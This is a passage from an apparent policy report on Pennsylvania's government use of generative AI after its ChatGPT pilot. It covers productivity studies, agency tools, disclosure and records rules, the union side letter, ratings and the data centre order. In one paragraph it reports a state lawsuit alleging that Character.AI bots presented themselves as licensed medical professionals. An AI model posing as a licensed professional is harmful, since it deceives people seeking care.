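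A second British evaluation, the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), surveyed 1,716 Copilot users and a comparison group of 2,535 non-users, and estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day. This estimate is not directly comparable with Pennsylvania's because it appears to be an average over eight kinds of task, not their total. It also depended heavily on who had volunteered, since it was only about 11 minutes before researchers adjusted for interest in AI. Pennsylvania also relied on volunteers but had no group of non-users, so it could not make such an adjustment.

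The strongest recent study of working time was done at private companies. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, randomly gave about half of 7,137 workers at 66 firms access to Copilot and tracked everyone's activity through software logs. Workers who were offered Copilot spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email, or about 16 minutes less per working day. Those who used it in at least half of the weeks spent 3.6 fewer hours a week, or about 43 minutes less per working day. Time in meetings did not change.

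These savings are well below 95 minutes, but they cover only email, and the workers may have saved time on other tasks. Dillon and colleagues found no significant rise in the number of documents workers wrote and could not judge quality because the logs did not record the content of the work. Three of the four authors work at Microsoft, which sells Copilot, but random assignment and automatic logs make overly optimistic estimates less likely than an exit survey does.

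The study of work quality that most closely matches Pennsylvania's office work is a randomised trial with 143 employees of Ireland's central bank, reported in *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025). Graders scored the answers without knowing who had used AI. On questions about a long document, people with AI scored 17% higher and recorded finishing in 33 minutes, compared with 50 for those without it. On data analysis, people with AI scored 12% lower and saved no significant time. An average across all tasks, like Pennsylvania's 95 minutes, would not show that difference.

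Pennsylvania could have run a similar test at little extra cost. It had more volunteers than places in the first phase, so some employees waited months for a licence. The state could have chosen the first cohort by lottery, then compared how that cohort and the employees still waiting did on the same few timed tasks.

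## State AI policy since the pilot

Pennsylvania expanded access to AI tools after the pilot ended in March 2025. By August 2026, more than 3,000 state employees were using them, and another 6,000 were taking the required training before getting access, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The state paid $25 a month for each of the 721 users who had ChatGPT Enterprise, or about $216,000 a year. Most of the other users had tools that cost the state nothing extra.

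### How far use has spread

In February 2026, roughly 300 state employees were using ChatGPT and about 2,200 other tools, such as Microsoft's Copilot, which comes with the state's general Microsoft licence, according to WPSU's *Public access to Pennsylvania officials’ AI conversations may be limited* (2026). The total passed 3,000 in April, across 35 agencies, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Expands Safe and Responsible AI Across State Government*.

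ChatGPT licences more than doubled between February and August, but the published total has stayed at "more than 3,000" since April. That is enough for about 4% of the roughly 80,000 employees under the governor. Massachusetts, by comparison, announced in February 2026 that it would offer ChatGPT to all 40,000 executive branch employees.

The total may also overstate regular use. The April announcement describes more than 3,000 employees using generative AI "in their daily work", but the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's timeline describes over 3,000 as having completed the training required before they can start. Some of them may rarely use the tools, since almost half of the pilot's participants used ChatGPT only sporadically.

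### What agencies use it for

The largest documented use of AI is at the Department of Human Services. Since October 2025 the department has used it to check the supporting documents that people must upload when they apply for benefits through COMPASS, the state's online system. The tool checks for blurriness, image quality and relevance, and tells applicants about problems so they can send a better copy. By April 2026 it had scanned nearly 400,000 documents and flagged about 30% of them.

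Code for America's *Government AI Landscape Assessment* (2026), a review by a nonprofit that works on government technology, reports that the tool cut illegible or incorrect documents by 80% and saved county staff more than 700 hours. Both figures come from the state. If they cover the same period as the 400,000 scans, staff saved about 21 seconds for each flagged document. Applicants may gain more, because they can fix a bad scan at once instead of waiting for a caseworker to find it. Neither account reports how often the software flags a readable document.

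The Board of Pardons uses AI to copy information from handwritten clemency applications into its online tracking system. A misread date or offence could matter a great deal to the applicant, and the state has not said how often staff have to correct the results.

The Department of Labor & Industry rebuilt its unemployment chatbots in June 2025. The AI matches each question to an answer staff approved in advance, and if no answer fits, the chatbot passes the person to an employee. The number of customers the benefits chatbot handled on its own rose by about 65%. Heavier traffic could explain part of that rise, and the figure does not measure how many people got the right answer.

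This design would suit the food-assistance chatbot because it could not invent an eligibility rule, though it could still match a question to the wrong answer. A chatbot that creates no new content probably falls outside the 2023 order's definition of generative AI, as does software that flags blurry scans. The order's duties on disclosure and bias testing may therefore not apply to either, even though the state presents both as products of the approach that began with the order.

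Mélanie Terrasse, the head of user research at Pennsylvania's digital services team, told Nihill that the state began with the lowest-risk uses (*How Pennsylvania achieved a successful AI rollout*, 2026). The state has also completed more than 50 pilots of ideas from agencies and individual employees, including tools for summarising text and routing requests, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Code for America Names Pennsylvania Under Governor Shapiro a National Leader* (2026). That announcement does not include the pilots' results.

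### The rules, and who can check them

The state reviews its AI policies every year. Under the current rules, a person must be involved in any work that generative AI produces, and agencies must tell residents when they are dealing directly with AI. Employees may not enter personal, confidential or nonpublic information into generative AI tools. In March 2026 the state added hiring guidance that allows generative AI for drafting, practising and summarising, but not for making hiring decisions or answering interview questions.

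The disclosure rule also covers documents. The policy, as quoted by WPSU, requires staff to disclose generative AI "even if it was only used to generate a portion of the content" and to name the system and version. The state has applied this narrowly. One employee asked ChatGPT to summarise an article on zoning reform, and Shapiro's Housing Action Plan contains similar language. The administration said it did not have to disclose this because the summary "did not meaningfully influence decision-making". That is plausible, since housing advocates often propose the same reforms, but this test lets officials decide for themselves whether their use of AI mattered.

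Outsiders have little way to check such decisions. When the public radio station WITF asked more than two dozen agencies for employees' ChatGPT logs, the governor's office refused, calling them personal working notes and internal deliberations. In February 2026 the state's Office of Open Records, which hears appeals, largely agreed, though an agency must still prove that an exemption applies. In Washington state, where a reporter obtained thousands of pages of logs from local governments, many AI-generated documents lacked a clear label, contrary to state guidelines.

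The Governing Board's work is also hard to see. A 2025 version of the state's AI page, *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, listed the board's twelve seats but had no minutes, inventory of AI systems, audits or bias tests. It still promised more information "after the first meeting" of the board, although the board had met in October 2023. Vermont and Connecticut publish inventories of the AI their agencies use, according to Code for America's *Government AI Landscape Analysis* (2026). A similar inventory in Pennsylvania would let residents see which agency is responsible for the benefits software and whether anyone has tested it for bias.

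### Protections for workers

Steve Catanese is president of SEIU Local 668, a union that represents about 10,000 state workers. When the state announced the pilot, he worried that AI would threaten their jobs and asked for talks. In March 2025, the talks led to a public letter from the governor and a separate agreement with the union.

Shapiro's letter, dated March 21, sets out eight principles for using generative AI. He wrote that the state would adopt the tools to improve efficiency, "not with the agenda of substituting Commonwealth employees with AI", and would include union-covered employees in future pilots, according to Route Fifty's *Pennsylvania governor says AI has ‘real promise’* (2025). The principles also include a joint group of workers and managers to evaluate uses of AI, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Leads the Way in Responsible, Ethical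 Use of AI*. The letter is a statement of policy, and a later governor could drop it.

The state's agreement with the union is stronger than the 2023 order. *How the Pennsylvania government and a major union agreed to AI protections*, a case study by the nonprofit Partnership on AI, describes the agreement as a binding "side letter". It defines a public employee as a person and commits the state to keeping a human in the loop, meaning that workers "oversee, review, and guide" what AI tools produce. In *Bargaining Victory*, Miller and Conti-Cook (2025), who advised the union, wrote that the agreement has no end date, puts people at every step of a process rather than only the last, and provides for monitoring of discriminatory effects. A union can usually take a breach of a binding agreement to arbitration, a remedy that the 2023 order does not offer employees.

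The side letter also formally establishes the joint group, called the Generative AI Labor and Management Collaboration Group. Miller and Conti-Cook called it a worker board that would "oversee implementation", but the state describes it as a way to give employees a greater voice. Its members are SEIU-represented employees and managers from the Department of Human Services. In the group's first year, they discussed how AI could help caseworkers, and the state said it used their ideas to improve COMPASS and reduce errors in food assistance. The state's account does not mention any tool that the group blocked or changed against management's wishes.

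Catanese told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the deal was not "fully guaranteed forever" but gave his members some protection that almost no other public servants have. As far as he knows, no other state has agreed to AI protections through collective bargaining. Most of his members are still seriously worried about their long-term future. Others hope that AI will lighten their workload, though limits on the data they can enter make the benefits hard to judge so far.

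His caution is justified, because an agency could comply with a rule that people must review AI's work while employing half as many caseworkers. In *These 3 Agreements Secured AI Protections for 30,000 Union Workers*, Partnership on AI concluded that labour leaders may need more outside help to design long-term protections against job losses.

### What outside experts think

Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, questions whether human reviewers have enough training to "identify subtle or nonobvious errors". The state requires every user to take a course on responsible AI from InnovateUS, a public-sector training provider, and employees can then take more targeted courses, according to Government Technology. But completing a course does not prove that someone can catch mistakes. A reviewer can look up a court case and find that it does not exist, but may not notice that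 a summary has left out one exception to a benefits rule. The state could test reviewers by planting known errors in AI drafts and counting how many they find.

Sharma also doubts that politicians would admit an AI project had failed and roll it back, which she called "a tough sell". Pennsylvania was more candid than this suggests, and published many of the pilot's failures. Analysts at the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Nihill that other organisations should do as the state did and find such problems before giving a tool to everyone. But the state considered the pilot a success, so publishing its flaws did not require anyone to reverse course. Details of any abandoned projects among the 50 later pilots would be a better test of Sharma's point.

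Mark Fagan, a lecturer at Harvard's Kennedy School, argues that governments should first find where their services cause trouble and then ask whether AI is the best solution. The document checker meets this standard fairly well, because unreadable uploads can delay applications, but the state should compare it with cheaper remedies, such as clearer instructions for taking photographs. The ChatGPT pilot instead started with the tool, which the state gave to volunteers to study how they used it. Bry Pardoe, the state's chief information officer, says the state is "thoughtful and deliberate" about where it uses AI.

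Code for America gave Pennsylvania some of its highest ratings. It rated the 50 states and Washington, D.C. as early, developing, established or advanced in each of four stages of AI adoption.

| Stage | What the rating covers | Pennsylvania | Places rated higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readiness | Leadership, staff skills and technical infrastructure | Advanced | 0 |
| Piloting | Controlled trials with oversight and evaluation | Established | 4 |
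| Implementation | Reliable use of AI in everyday operations | Established | 0 |
| Impact | Measuring results and learning from them | Established | 0 |

In its June 2026 response, Pennsylvania called itself "a top-rated state" for piloting, implementation and impact. The claim is wrong for piloting, where Ohio, Texas, Utah and Vermont all scored higher.

The ratings mostly measure how well a state has organised itself to use AI. Researchers relied on public documents and news coverage, and states could comment on drafts. Data on results was so scarce that the researchers often rated a state's capacity to evaluate impact instead of the impact itself. Pennsylvania's "established" rating for impact therefore does not show that residents get better services. Code for America praised the state's pilot evaluation as high-quality, even though the evaluation's main result was a self-reported time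 saving. Code for America's criteria for "established" implementation include keeping an inventory of AI systems; Pennsylvania may have one, but it is not on the state's AI page.

### From state agencies to private companies

In 2026 Shapiro also began to target private companies' conduct. In February he released an AI literacy toolkit and created an AI Enforcement Task Force to protect residents from AI scams and risky chatbots. The Department of State, which oversees professional licences, set up a form for reporting chatbots that appear to practise medicine or offer mental health treatment. In May the department sued Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots, alleging that it presented its bots as licensed medical professionals. The lawsuit targets one specific harm, much as CMU's Zico Kolter had recommended for legislation, but the state does not credit him or CMU. Shapiro has also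 asked the legislature for new laws against predatory AI.

Shapiro then turned to the data centres that AI companies depend on. He had once courted data centres, but public opposition grew over their energy use and local control, and his proposed standards stalled in a divided legislature, according to Axios' *Shapiro puts new guardrails on Pa. data centers* (2026). On August 18 he signed the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Executive Order 2026-05* (2026), "Protecting Pennsylvania Consumers from Data Center Impacts".

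The order covers new permit applications for data centres with a peak demand above 25 megawatts. Developers can sign an agreement to meet the governor's standards on energy costs, openness, jobs and the environment. If they sign, the Department of Environmental Protection reviews their applications as they come in and makes the standards a condition of approval where the law allows. Developers that do not sign can still apply, but the department will not start its review until they have local approval and any water permits they need. It also will not issue any permits until it has reviewed all of a project's applications.

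The governor's office described this more strongly in the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Governor Shapiro Signs Executive Order on Data Center Development* (2026), saying that agencies would "require all data center proposals applying for permits" to meet the standards. The order itself allows developers that refuse to take a slower route. Refusing could still be expensive, because the order makes compliance a condition of a sales tax exemption for data centre equipment.

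On electricity, the order directs a state lawyer to argue before the Public Utility Commission that data centres should pay the costs they cause and lose power first in an emergency. The commission makes the decision. Like the 2023 order, this one creates no rights enforceable against the state in court, but it has more practical force because developers need permits and want tax breaks. The industry's main trade group said it shared Shapiro's goals but did not want rules "changed midstream", according to E&E News' *Pennsylvania Gov. Shapiro signs order to limit new data centers*.

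In September 2026, at the AI Horizons summit in Pittsburgh, Governor Shapiro called on the federal government to regulate the development of AI. He also wanted the United States to press China for "practical guardrails" (Koscinski and Potter, *Shapiro calls on Trump to regulate artificial intelligence development*, 2026). Days earlier, President Trump had accepted the need for some regulation but proposed no specific rules, and he had blamed warnings about AI on unnamed "negative forces" (PBS News, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). Shapiro's speech favored tighter control of AI, whereas in 2023 he had mainly warned against banning it in government.

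Neither the state's accounts of the chatbot measures nor the data centre order mentions CMU or Jahanian. CMU's documented role is still to advise the state on its own use of AI. Experts at CMU and the University of Pennsylvania answer officials' questions as needed when the state considers new tools and policies. The state's timeline dates new agreements with both universities to October and November 2025, somewhat later than the wording of CMU's announcement suggests.

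### The future of the 2023 order

In April 2026, Pennsylvania listed its next steps as more training, more agency pilots, continued oversight and stronger consumer safeguards. The list did not include amending the order or asking the legislature to make it law.

The order therefore still depends on whoever is governor. The union's side letter may last longer, because it has no end date and its negotiators were already thinking about the time after Shapiro leaves office, according to Miller and Conti-Cook.
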